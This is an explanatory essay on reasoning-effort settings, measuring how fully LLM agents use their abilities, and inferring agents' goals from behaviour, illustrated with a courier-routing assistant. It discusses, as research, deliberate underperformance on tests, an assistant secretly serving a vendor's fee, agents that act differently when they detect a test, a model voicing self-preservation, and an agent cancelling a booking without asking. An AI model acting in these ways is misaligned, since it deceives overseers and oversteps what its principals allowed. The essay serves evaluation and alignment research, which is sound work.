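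According to Google Cloud, Gemini 2.5 and earlier models take a reasoning token budget, which is only a soft limit, while Gemini 3 models take named reasoning levels.

| Company | Levels, where the model supports them | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | High on most models, medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 |
| OpenAI | none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | Depends on the model; medium on GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
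| Google Cloud (Gemini 3) | minimal, low, medium, high | Depends on the model; high on Gemini 3 Flash preview, minimal on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |

The effort setting only partly determines how much a model reasons. OpenAI's models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks at every setting. Claude can skip written reasoning on some requests even at max, and Anthropic notes that it tends to reason less per request as a conversation grows longer. Anthropic's setting applies to all output, not only reasoning, so Claude also tends to make fewer tool calls at lower levels.

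Asking a model in ordinary words to reason less may have less effect than the effort setting. In Anthropic's tests, adding "Answer directly without deliberating" to a message did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from reasoning when the setting was medium or higher.

### When a higher setting means trying harder

A student who gets an extra hour in an exam may check the answers or stare out of the window. Raising a token ceiling is like granting the hour. Raising the effort level also asks the model to use the hour, but the model may still use it badly or for something else. A higher setting is a sign of trying harder for the principal if three conditions hold:

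- *Aim:* the added computation serves the principal's goal.
- *Response:* the results improve with the added computation, on tasks where the model has room to improve.
- *Stopping:* the model stops for reasons the principal would accept.

Suppose the courier's assistant checks 10 routes at medium effort and returns routes that average 118 minutes. At high effort it checks 30, and the average falls to 117. The results responded to the extra effort, but if all 20 extra routes pass the depot, most of the added work went toward the vendor's fee. Now suppose the assistant spreads the extra checks over the whole map, and the average stays at 112 minutes because it had already found the best routes at medium effort. The results don't respond, but nothing suggests a lack of effort, so the response condition applies only where the model has room to improve.

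Aim is the hardest condition to check from outside. OpenAI charges for reasoning tokens but does not return the raw reasoning. Anthropic returns a summary or nothing, but bills for the full text either way. The firm can count the tokens and read the assistant's map queries, so it would see 20 extra lookups around the depot. It could not tell from the token count whether 5,000 tokens of hidden reasoning went into comparing routes or thinking of an excuse for a detour.

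### How far results respond

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran Claude Fable 5.1 at all five effort levels on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The score rose from 58 at low to 66 at max, while output rose from 13.1 million tokens to 143.7 million, an average gain of about 2.3 points each time the output doubled. Going from xhigh to max raised the score only from 65 to 66, while the cost per task rose from $2.72 to $3.76. Anthropic's advice for Fable 5.2 is similar. It says that most of the gain is already present at high and that gains above that level are uneven.

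The effect of raising the effort setting also varies between models on the same test. On FrontierCode Diamond, a set of hard programming tasks, scores for the Fable 5 family rose from 11.5% at low to 30.9% at max, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed at about 5% to 6% at every level (Digital Applied, 2026, summarizing Anthropic's system card for Fable 5). GPT-5.5's extra computation may have been badly directed, or the tasks may have been too hard for it at any level of effort. Flat scores are consistent with both explanations, so they are weak evidence that a model isn't trying.

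Token counts are an even weaker measure of effort when the models differ. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the two models tie at 53 on the index at max effort, but Astra uses 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 5.1 uses 78,000. That difference doesn't show that Fable 5.1 tried nearly three times as hard. The score also means little without its test conditions, because eight days earlier the company had reported 66 for Fable 5.1 at the same effort level.

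*s1* (2025), a study of ways to control how long a model reasons, measures two properties separately. *Control* is the share of runs in which token use stays within the intended limits, and *scaling* is the average slope of accuracy against tokens. If control is poor, accuracy may stay flat across effort settings only because the model did not use more computation when asked to. The methods in the study eventually stopped improving accuracy, or failed because they lost control of the length or filled the context window.

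### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

*Inverse scaling* is a decline in accuracy as some resource grows. Researchers first studied it in larger models, which sometimes repeated common falsehoods more often than smaller ones. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Gema and colleagues built tasks on which models did worse as they reasoned longer.

Some tasks were counting questions with distracting details. For instance, a model is told that it has an apple and an orange, along with an irrelevant probability about their varieties, and must say how many fruits it has. Claude models became more distracted by the details as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's o-series models resisted the distractions but were misled when a simple question resembled a famous puzzle. In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, they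 relied less on study hours and more on features that predicted grades less well. All the models had trouble keeping track of long logic puzzles.

Such a decline is weaker evidence of another goal when it occurs in a chain of reasoning than when it occurs in a search that keeps its best result. A model can write the right answer early and then abandon it as it keeps reasoning, because it returns its last conclusion even if an earlier one was better. The model that miscounts the fruit seems to be working on the question it was asked, but badly. Gema and colleagues suggest that training may unintentionally encourage models to use extra computation incorrectly. This would be a fault in how the model was built and would not require it to have a goal of its own.

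These models date from 2025, and their successors are much stronger, but more effort still does not always help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 includes a correction that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, at high effort rather than max. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic warns that max can lead to overthinking on some tasks that need structured output or less intelligence. This is practical advice, and Anthropic does not say how large the effect is. When the principal can predict such a decline, it is sensible to choose a lower setting.

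### When a model stops too early

A user who chooses low effort has asked the assistant to save money, and stopping early does that. Anthropic says that in long agent prompts at low effort, Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early. A courier firm that knows this and chooses low effort to save money has accepted the risk, so the assistant can stop early and still meet the stopping condition.

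It is less clear that the firm accepted longer routes if it never chose an effort level. Opus 5 defaults to high and Opus 5.5 to medium, so a firm that upgrades without setting the level gets less effort than before. Anthropic documents the change and advises customers to run their own tests instead of carrying settings over. But if the firm relies on a vendor, the vendor reads that advice, not the firm. If the vendor then keeps the savings and leaves the firm with longer routes, the firm has not knowingly accepted them.

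A high setting doesn't rule out early stopping either. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* includes ending a turn before the work is done among the behaviors developers may need to correct. On GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional work, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task at max effort and scored about 45 rating points below its predecessor, which took 45 turns. Astra may have stopped too soon, but it beat the same predecessor by six points on the overall index, so a short run doesn't necessarily mean low effort. A tester could check whether the model stopped too soon by telling it to continue and seeing whether the work improves. If it does, the tester still has to work out why the model stopped, since it may have misjudged the quality of its work or how much effort continuing would take.

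### Whether more reasoning makes a model safer

The evidence on whether more reasoning makes models safer is mixed. In early 2025, Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI found that many adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model misbehave) succeeded less often when two early reasoning models used more test-time compute, though there were important exceptions. More reasoning gives a model more chance to notice that a request conflicts with its rules.

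Gema and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed a stronger wish for self-preservation when it reasoned longer. The extra reasoning may have revealed a preference that the model left unstated when it reasoned less, or it may have led the model to write what a thoughtful character in its position would say. Such statements are weaker evidence than actions, but someone who tested the model only with short reasoning would have reported less of this behavior.

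For agents, low and high effort may carry different risks. Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a check at low effort, which could let a harmful mistake through. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 limits its work at lower effort levels to what the user asked for. This suggests that unrequested actions are more likely at higher levels, where Claude may also make more tool calls. For example, a courier firm's assistant might miss a bridge closure at low effort, but at high effort it might notice the closure and cancel the firm's booking with a garage on the far side without asking.

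### Reporting alignment findings by level

A report of an alignment finding should state the effort level the testers used. For example, Anthropic reports in its September 2026 system card that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. A developer who plans to run the model at low effort needs to know whether that difference also appears at low effort, and how large it is there.

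Suppose the courier firm tests its assistant at high effort on 100 mornings and finds no unexplained detours past the depot. If the true rate were 3%, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no detours in 100 mornings, so the firm can be fairly confident that the rate at high is below 3%. The trial gives no bound for low or max. Even good results at both low and max would not establish what happens at medium, because nobody has proved anything for learned effort levels like Khalaf and colleagues' result for best-of-*n*.

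Findings about one model do not carry over to another model at the same effort level. Sonnet 5.5's levels produce different amounts of reasoning from Sonnet 5's, and Anthropic says that Fable 5 at lower settings often outperforms earlier models at xhigh. Published comparisons can also mix levels. For FrontierCode 2.0, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 49.1% for Fable 5.2, labeled xhigh, beside 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, labeled medium.

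The level a developer requests may not be the one that runs. Vercel, whose gateway passes requests to several companies' models, changes every level to high except low for Gemini 3 models. A different model may even answer. In Artificial Analysis' test of Fable 5.1, older Claude models produced about 4% of the output because safety filters redirected some requests to them. OpenAI's pro mode, which does more work to produce each answer, is a separate setting from effort, so "GPT-6 at high" could describe two quite different amounts of computation.

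A useful report would therefore give the model's exact version, the effort level and mode used, any token ceiling, and the number of tokens and tool calls the model used. If the courier firm can test only one level, it should test the one it will use and have the vendor set that level explicitly, so that a new default does not change it. The firm needs a new trial whenever the model or level changes.

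## Measuring how much of its ability an agent uses

A trial at one effort level shows how well an assistant did, but the firm also needs to know how well it could have done. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) estimate this by testing the separate skills a task requires, then calculating how well the model would do if it used all of them fully.

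They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal." Their measure is

GD = (E[R_actual] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_attainable] − E[R_random]),

where R is the return, or total reward, on the task. The formula has the same form as the earlier score for courier routes. Here the baseline is what the agent would earn by choosing actions at random, and the reference is the most that an agent with its measured abilities could earn.

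Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm, the model's towers average 17 cm, and its measured skills would allow 18 cm. Its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or 2/3. A less skilled model that also averages 17 cm, but could do no better, scores 1. A negative score means the model did worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the testers underestimated its ability.

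### The block-stacking experiment

Everitt and colleagues' models worked in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block's height, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the true height. The instructions described this error and set no limit on the number of readings. With one reading per block, a model that ranks blocks by their readings will judge an 8 cm block taller than a 9 cm block about 20% of the time. Averaging four readings per block reduces this to about 5%.

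| Task | What the model had to do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower from two of them | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible | Listing arrangements, calculating their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite random changes to 20% of its actions and irrelevant text in 20% of the status updates | The same three, plus building a given arrangement |
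| Combined | Plan and build the two towers without knowing the heights in advance | All five |

Everitt and colleagues estimated ability only from the separate skill tests. For information gathering, they recorded each model's errors when its only task was to estimate one block's height. Each simulation added errors drawn from this record to the true heights, chose the two blocks that then seemed tallest, and noted their true heights. The average over 10,000 simulations gave the attainable return.

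They queried eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task or skill test 30 times at each number of blocks. They also tried models that reason at length before answering, but left them out because these models often made up the environment's replies.

### Where the models fell short

Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Even they seemed to fall somewhat short on the two tasks that involved measuring, although the margins of error leave this uncertain.

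Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and went ahead without taking them. The towers it built were not the best available.

Taking fewer readings can be sensible, since to build the tallest tower, a model only has to identify the two tallest blocks. In another run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured the two most promising blocks four times each and the other two once each, and it built the best tower. Everitt and colleagues accept that measuring less would be justified if the models still arranged the blocks optimally, but most of them did not.

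The score also differed from plain performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high because they did about as well as their separate skills would allow. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they did no better than the other models on this task, even though they could build a given arrangement almost without error when that was the whole task.

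Conversation length does not fully explain the shortfall. Long conversations can make a model less accurate, so Everitt and colleagues had the Gemini models do the skill tests one after another in a single conversation at least as long as the full task. The models generally still did better on these tests than on the full task.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. That order also broadly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, except for the Gemini models. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" made it build taller towers in the information-gathering task, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it build lower ones. Even with encouragement, its towers stayed far below the attainable height.

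### Evidence from newer models

Newer models have long since superseded all eight. Later studies of such models do not use the same score, but some make similar comparisons.

*No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) compared how three models worked on the same tasks when each task had a fresh session and when up to 40 tasks ran in a row in a single session. The tasks included office work in simulated phone apps and repairs to real software. In the shared sessions, the models wrote 20% to 60% less and took 26% to 51% fewer turns. On the phone tasks, the drop began with the second task, long before the session's history filled the model's context window.

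Two of the three models lost almost no accuracy in continuing sessions. Opus 4.6 stayed within 1.7 percentage points of its fresh-session average and GPT-5.4 within 0.3, partly because they could reuse what they had learned about the software. DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points on average. On one set of phone tasks, it succeeded 70.1% of the time in fresh sessions and lost between 5.3 and 6.3 points in continuing ones. If a random agent would never succeed, DeepSeek's goal-directedness on those tasks was a little over 0.9.

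This comparison uses the whole task to measure ability, so nobody has to calculate how separate skills would combine. However, some of the loss may come from the long history rather than from unused ability. When Froger and colleagues let the models keep much more of that history on the software tasks, all three did worse.

Agents fall further short on larger tasks. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on business tasks of five sizes, built from reusable procedures. The models completed 90.4% of individual goals on the smallest tasks and 46.8% on the largest. They also stopped early more often on the largest tasks. Runs that ended with less than a quarter of the goals completed and over half of the tool calls unused accounted for 2.4% of failed final answers on the smallest tasks and 54.0% on the largest.

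The models' rankings were less stable here than in the block-stacking experiment. Qwen3.8-Flash's goal completion rate was 5.4 percentage points higher than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's on the smallest tasks, but 7.2 points lower on the largest. Although these are differences in performance rather than goal-directedness, they are a reason to measure an assistant on tasks of the size it will do in practice.

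### What a low score can mean

An agent may stop with most of its budget left because it does not know what to do next, rather than because it isn't trying. Everitt and colleagues assume that a model can see how the separate skills fit together. They read the transcripts and found that the models nearly always had the right general approach, although on three of the four tasks the models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

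That assumption fails on some harder tasks. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient obtain care, such as by finding out which insurer pays for a walker and getting the patient's consent to share records. Of the runs that left required work undone, 71% ended because the agent declared the case finished. None of Gemini 3.7 Flash's incomplete runs reached the 150-action limit. When the model received a list of steps that would work, it met every requirement in 91.5% of its runs, up from 29.8%. With the same help, Muse Spark 1.2 improved from 44.0% to 97.2%.

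So these two models could carry out the steps but often failed to find them. This makes unwillingness to work a less likely explanation for their early stopping, but still a possible one, since they might have found the steps by searching longer.

A model may also intend to do something and do it badly. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models choose experiments in fields such as protein engineering. The models mentioned exploring in 92% of their written reasoning but mostly chose candidates close to ones they had already tested. Removing the record of earlier results from the prompt restored exploration. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models lacked the competence to explore, not the intention. Their scale runs from 0 for random choices to 1 for the best statistical method, so a low score may reflect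 limited ability.

Another possible cause is a trained habit of brevity. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, a 2026 paper, notes that developers typically optimize agents to finish with few interactions, which discourages exploration. If such a habit made a model take one reading per block, different training might change that. Froger and colleagues trained a model on sequences of tasks in continuing sessions, rewarding it for each task's result and for that task's effect on later ones. On software tasks unlike those in its training, the model then ran tests in 2.7 turns per task, up from about 1.1, but still wrote only about half as much as in fresh sessions.

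The principal may want the agent to keep its work short. The block-stacking tasks did not penalize readings, so a model that took fewer could only do worse. The courier firm does pay for delay, so it would have to subtract that cost from the return before calculating the score. Otherwise an assistant that kept the van waiting for an hour to save one minute on the road could score 1. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) describes this kind of excess in a coding agent that may spend several minutes re-reading a familiar project before changing two lines.

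The score covers only the goal stated in the prompt, so a model may also score low because it is serving another goal, which could be the vendor's fee or a rule the principal would endorse. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) found that agents working in a set of simulated apps usually saw documentation for a command that would return the complete solution, but used it in fewer than 7% of attempts. Engländer and colleagues attribute this to a lack of curiosity. However, an agent that regarded the command as cheating would also avoid it, and its principal might approve.

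For the same reason, a high score does not prove alignment. Someone who asks for a task usually also wants the agent to stop if the task turns out to be dangerous. *Just Do It!?* (2025) reports that agents operating a computer intended to pursue the requested goal at the expense of feasibility, safety or reliability in 80.8% of its tests on average.

The courier firm can test some of these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If the assistant finds better routes once it has a search plan to follow, it probably had trouble combining its skills. If it finds them once the firm tells it that extra map queries are free, it was probably saving effort. If neither change helps and the missing queries all concern roads that avoid the depot, the firm has reason to check whether the assistant is pursuing another goal.

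### Why measured ability may be too low

The skill tests have to bring out everything the model can do. Everitt and colleagues argue that a small task demands less goal-directedness than a large one, and the models did measure more carefully in the small tasks, which supports this. But they may still not have done their best there.

Poor test conditions can also hide ability. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that a low benchmark result may reflect incidental failures rather than a real limit. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR found that, on some agent tasks, the way testers prompted and equipped a model made a much larger difference than the choice of model version.

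A model might also underperform deliberately. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, warn that a system with misaligned goals could fail a safety test if failing was useful to it. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats any evaluation result as a lower bound on a model's ability, partly because models can underperform strategically.

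Underestimating a model's ability makes its goal-directedness score too high. The model whose towers average 17 cm has the skills to average 18. If it holds back in the skill tests so that only 17 cm seems attainable, its score rises from 2/3 to 1, although its towers are no taller. A model that held back equally in the skill tests and the full task would also score 1. If the rest of the calculation is sound, the score is therefore an upper bound on how fully the model uses its abilities.

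A low score is therefore more reliable than a high one. The firm can tighten the bound by testing each skill with several prompts and tools, choosing the best combination, and measuring ability again with fresh runs. It should also watch for scores above 1, which would mean the assistant did better on the full task than its skill tests predicted. Even with these steps, the model could still be holding back under every condition the firm tries.

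### Measuring propensities apart from abilities

A *propensity* is what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. Everitt and colleagues separate the two by estimating ability and dividing by it. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) instead use questions easy enough that ability should hardly matter, so wrong answers reveal a tendency.

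More ability never hurts in the standard statistical model of test results, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. An investor who avoids every risk does badly, and so does one who takes them all. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question a band of suitable levels, from *b*₁ to *b*₂. The probability that a system with propensity θ succeeds is

P = A × s(*a*(θ − *b*₁)) × s(*a*(*b*₂ − θ)), with s(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

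The first s falls toward 0 when θ is too low, and the second falls toward 0 when θ is too high. The number *a* sets how sharply they fall, and A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1. For example, suppose a system that prefers red objects must choose between a red pot containing $100 and a blue pot containing more. If the blue pot contains $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If it contains $200, only a strong preference leads to the wrong choice, so the band is wider. Without an upper limit, the formula reduces to the standard model of ability.

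The study tested four propensities in twelve models: preference for red or blue, attitude to risk, introversion, and willingness to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge. Prompts pushed each model toward one extreme or the other, and in most cases the measured propensity closely followed the prompt.

Knowing the propensities only slightly improved predictions of success on other tasks. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which questions a model would answer correctly, and measured how often it ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. On six existing benchmarks, adding propensities to the ability ratings raised this figure by 1.9 percentage points when the classifier had not been trained on the benchmark. When it had been trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.15 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

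None of those four propensities is effort. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to 28 propensities, including conscientiousness and the need for achievement, defined as a tendency to seek excellence in one's own performance. One language model wrote 8,376 questions, each with an intended band, and a second model judged each question's band without seeing the intended one. The two bands matched exactly on 30.5% of the questions, and on 83.2% they were within one level of each other at both ends. This checks the questions but does not yet give any AI system a score.

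A band suits effort well because the courier firm wants enough map queries to find a good route, but not so many that the van leaves late. But the battery's questions are multiple-choice, so a model could choose every conscientious answer and still measure each block only once.

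## Inferring goals and planning limits from behavior

The courier firm can learn more from the routes its assistant returns than from its answers to a questionnaire, but each route depends on both the assistant's goal and how well it searches. Route C could come from an assistant that is trying to save the firm time but searches badly, or from one that is trying to earn the vendor its fee and searches well. If the firm has only a log of past mornings' routes, it must infer both the goal and the search limits from the same data.

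Inverse reinforcement learning usually avoids this difficulty by assuming how the agent plans. It may assume that the agent always takes the best action, or that the probability of the agent taking an action rises exponentially with the action's value. Researchers call the second assumption *Boltzmann* or noisy rationality.

### Any goal fits any behavior

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can infer without such an assumption. They describe an agent as a pair (*p*, R), where R is its reward function and the *planner* *p* maps R to a policy, including any limits and biases in how it does so. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if *p*(R) = π. They suppose that the observer knows π completely, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise.

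Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward R, some planner *p* satisfies *p*(R) = π. One such planner returns π whatever reward it receives. So even an observer who knows the agent's behavior completely can't rule out any goal unless they can rule out some planners.

The ambiguity caused by not knowing how an agent plans differs from two more familiar ones. Behavior cannot reveal the scale of an agent's rewards, but this is harmless because doubling every reward leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. Different rewards may also lead to the same best policy in one environment, but an observer can tell them apart by watching an optimal agent in enough others. When the planner is unknown, observing more environments may not help, because the planner could be biased in all of them.

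Suppose that each morning the bridge is either clear, which makes the direct route quicker, or jammed, which makes the depot route quicker. The assistant always takes the quicker route, so the obvious explanation is that it wants to save time and plans well. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three *degenerate* pairs of planner and reward that fit any policy. The table gives each pair's rewards for this example.

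| Planner | Clear, direct | Clear, depot | Jammed, direct | Jammed, depot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns the observed routes whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

With the indifferent planner, the assistant has no goal. With the greedy planner, its only goal is to return the routes it does return. With the anti-greedy planner, its goal is to avoid those routes, and it always fails.

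### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Occam's razor is the principle of choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. Given the simplest pair compatible with π, a program can compute π by applying the planner to the reward, then turn π into any of the degenerate pairs with a few more instructions. If the simplest pair takes 10,000 bits and the conversion takes 100, no degenerate pair takes more than 10,100.

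A pair that matches our own judgments about a person probably needs a much longer description, because it has to specify where, and by how much, the person's choices fall short of their goals. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their own minds, which suggests that the policy alone doesn't determine these details. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture. They point out that a formal definition of a reasonable pair would probably solve the original problem.

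Their result about opposite goals does not depend on the conjecture. Let −*p* be the planner that, given any reward, does what *p* would do given the negative of that reward. Then −*p* with the reward −R produces the same policy as *p* with R, and the two minus signs add almost nothing to the program's length. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish an assistant that plans well and wants to save minutes from one that plans perversely and wants to waste them.

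Program length depends on the programming language. In a language where the single symbol "0" stood for the correct pair, that pair would be the simplest. The lengths of the shortest programs for the same pair in any two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to languages in which a few basic operations, such as finding a maximum or reversing a sign, have short programs. Most ordinary languages qualify, and anyone designing a language to give the correct pair a short program would already have to know which pair is correct.

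Even with this restriction, it is not entirely clear how strong the result is. A NeurIPS reviewer of the submitted version of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) noted that the number of pairs counted among the simplest grows exponentially with the allowance for these operations, so an allowance of 100 bits could make it astronomically large. The reviewer asked for an upper limit on the allowance but expected the central claim to hold.

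Counting running time as part of complexity does not solve the problem either. The indifferent planner does not use its reward, so it runs about as fast as the policy itself.

### What a wrong guess can cost

Suppose a system learns what a dispatcher wants by watching the dispatcher choose routes, and then plans on the dispatcher's behalf. Its *regret* is the value it loses by following a policy π when the dispatcher's true reward is R:

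Reg(π, R) = V\*(R) − V(π, R),

where V\*(R) is the value of the best policy for R. Tom Everitt and others proved in 2017 that every policy has some possible reward for which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have for any reward.

The bound follows from comparing a reward R with its negative, where R is the reward with the widest gap between its best and worst policies. The best policy for −R is the worst for R, so any policy's regrets under R and −R add up to this gap. At least one of the two regrets must therefore be at least half the gap.

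If possible routes take between 112 and 180 minutes, the gap is 68 minutes. A 146-minute route loses 34 minutes whether the dispatcher wants the shortest drive or the longest. The 112-minute route loses nothing if the dispatcher wants the shortest drive, but 68 minutes if the dispatcher wants the longest. The bound is this pessimistic because it allows for a dispatcher who wants the longest drive.

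### Whether goals are harder to infer than laws of physics

Some critics reply that every theory faces this difficulty. A physicist could "explain" all events by listing them and positing a law that whatever is on the list happens. Any theory can also be changed in two ways that cancel out. Nobody concludes from this that physicists cannot discover laws, so the critics see no reason why canceling minus signs should stop us from discovering goals. They add that the reasonable pair might still prove to be the shortest way to generate human behavior.

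That last possibility remains open, since Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture otherwise. The comparison with physics is less convincing because the two inferences have different uses. If two physical theories predict the same result for every experiment anyone could perform, an engineer can use either one. The pairs (*p*, R) and (−*p*, −R) produce the same policy, which is all anyone needs to predict what the dispatcher will do. But helping the dispatcher requires knowing R, and the two pairs imply opposite ways to help.

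The critics are right that the absurd pairs are easy to exclude. We can stipulate that a goal is something an agent's planning tends to promote, which is arguably part of the word's meaning. Kosoy's measure of goal-directedness relies on such a stipulation. It gives no credit for the zero reward or the reversed one, because a random policy always does at least as well on them, and it subtracts the complexity of a reward that copies the policy. But we have to supply the stipulation ourselves. We can't infer it from the behavior, which is the same with or without it. The stipulation also doesn't exclude any pair in which the agent pursues its goal with some competence, and the firm is choosing between two such pairs when it asks about the depot.

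### Shallow search for the firm or deep search for the vendor

Given thirty seconds, the assistant keeps returning route C. The firm could give it five minutes on the same machine and see whether it returns route A, which is 13 minutes quicker and avoids the depot. The table shows what five explanations predict.

| Explanation | Thirty seconds | Five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| It wants to save time, but searches near the depot first and runs out of time | C | A |
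| It wants the vendor's fee and searches everywhere | C | C |
| It wants to save time, but its search never leaves the roads near the depot | C | C |
| It counts the fee as worth ten minutes, and searches near the depot first | C | A |
| It wants the vendor's fee, but avoids the depot when it detects a test | C | A |

The larger budget distinguishes an assistant that searches shallowly for the firm from one that searches deeply for the vendor. However, an assistant could still return C because its search is faulty, and one that switches to A may still give some weight to the fee. More experiments can rule out more explanations. For instance, tests on mornings when the depot route is only five minutes slower would expose an assistant that counted the fee as worth ten minutes.

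It is harder to infer the goals of an assistant that recognizes tests. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that proofs about inferring goals from behavior typically assume that the agent's policy does not depend on how the observer collects the data. If the agent responds to being evaluated and the observer has only a limited number of interactions, this assumption fails and several goals may remain possible. Varying the planning budget helps only if the assistant behaves the same way in the trial as it does in ordinary use.

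### Stating assumptions about the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need *normative assumptions* that they cannot deduce from behavior alone. These assumptions specify what counts as roughly rational or which goals are more likely. People constantly judge one another's goals and often agree, so they must share such assumptions. An observer can also look inside the agent's algorithm, but this requires assumptions about what its parts mean.

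The firm might assume that the assistant's goal depends only on minutes and fees, that it uses extra time to pursue that goal, and that its search has no special difficulty with routes that avoid the depot. These assumptions would rule out the search that never leaves the roads near the depot. But they could be false, since the vendor may have based a crude search on the ring road, which happens to pass the depot.

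An observer could also take assumptions from bounded optimality, by supposing that the planner is a good one for the tasks that shaped it, given its limited computation. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult to do for humans, and object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as what evolution selected for. The developer of an AI system at least has a record of its training tasks, but the same objection applies because the system may have acquired a goal other than the one its developer rewarded.

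### Modeling known biases

When researchers know how an agent tends to go wrong, they can include those errors in the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + *kd* after a delay of *d*. With *k* = 1 and delays in days, the agent prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth $55 today. But it prefers $110 in 31 days, worth $3.44 today, to $100 in 30 days, worth $3.23. Offered the later pair, the agent will plan to wait for the $110, then change its mind on the thirtieth day and take the $100.

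In an example from Evans and colleagues, Alice takes the shortest path toward a vegetarian café but stops at a donut store on the way. A model that allows only random errors explains this poorly, since she could have reached another donut store more quickly. Their model can infer that Alice preferred the café and did not foresee the temptation. Beth has similar preferences but predicts that she would give in, so she takes a longer path that avoids the store. If a noodle shop on her path is closed, the model also allows for the possibility that she was heading there and didn't know it was closed.

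The model infers an agent's utilities, beliefs, discount rate and randomness together. In one test, an agent chose donuts twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, while a model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 people shown the same choices, 54% said the agent preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. The model's estimate was close to people's judgments, but neither result strongly favored the café. Agreement with people also shows only that the model's assumptions match theirs, not that those assumptions are true.

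For the courier's assistant, the firm would need a list of the ways routing programs fail. If the list left out a fault that caused detours, the method could wrongly attribute those detours to a preference. If the list included "overlooks routes that avoid the depot", the method could attribute detours to that fault even when an interest in the fee caused them.

### Inferring how long the agent searched

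Noisy rationality is a poor model of limited search because it makes an error's probability depend on how much the error costs, and not on how hard it was to avoid. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, instead treat the length of the search as a hidden quantity. The probability of action *a* in situation *s* is

P(*a* | *s*) = Σ P(β) × π(*a* | *s*; R, β), summed over all budgets β,

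where π(*a* | *s*; R, β) is what a given search algorithm would do with reward R after β steps. The method finds the reward and the distribution of budgets that best explain the observed actions together. It requires an *anytime* algorithm, one that can stop at any point and give an answer. One long run then shows what every shorter run would have done, so trying many budgets takes little extra computation.

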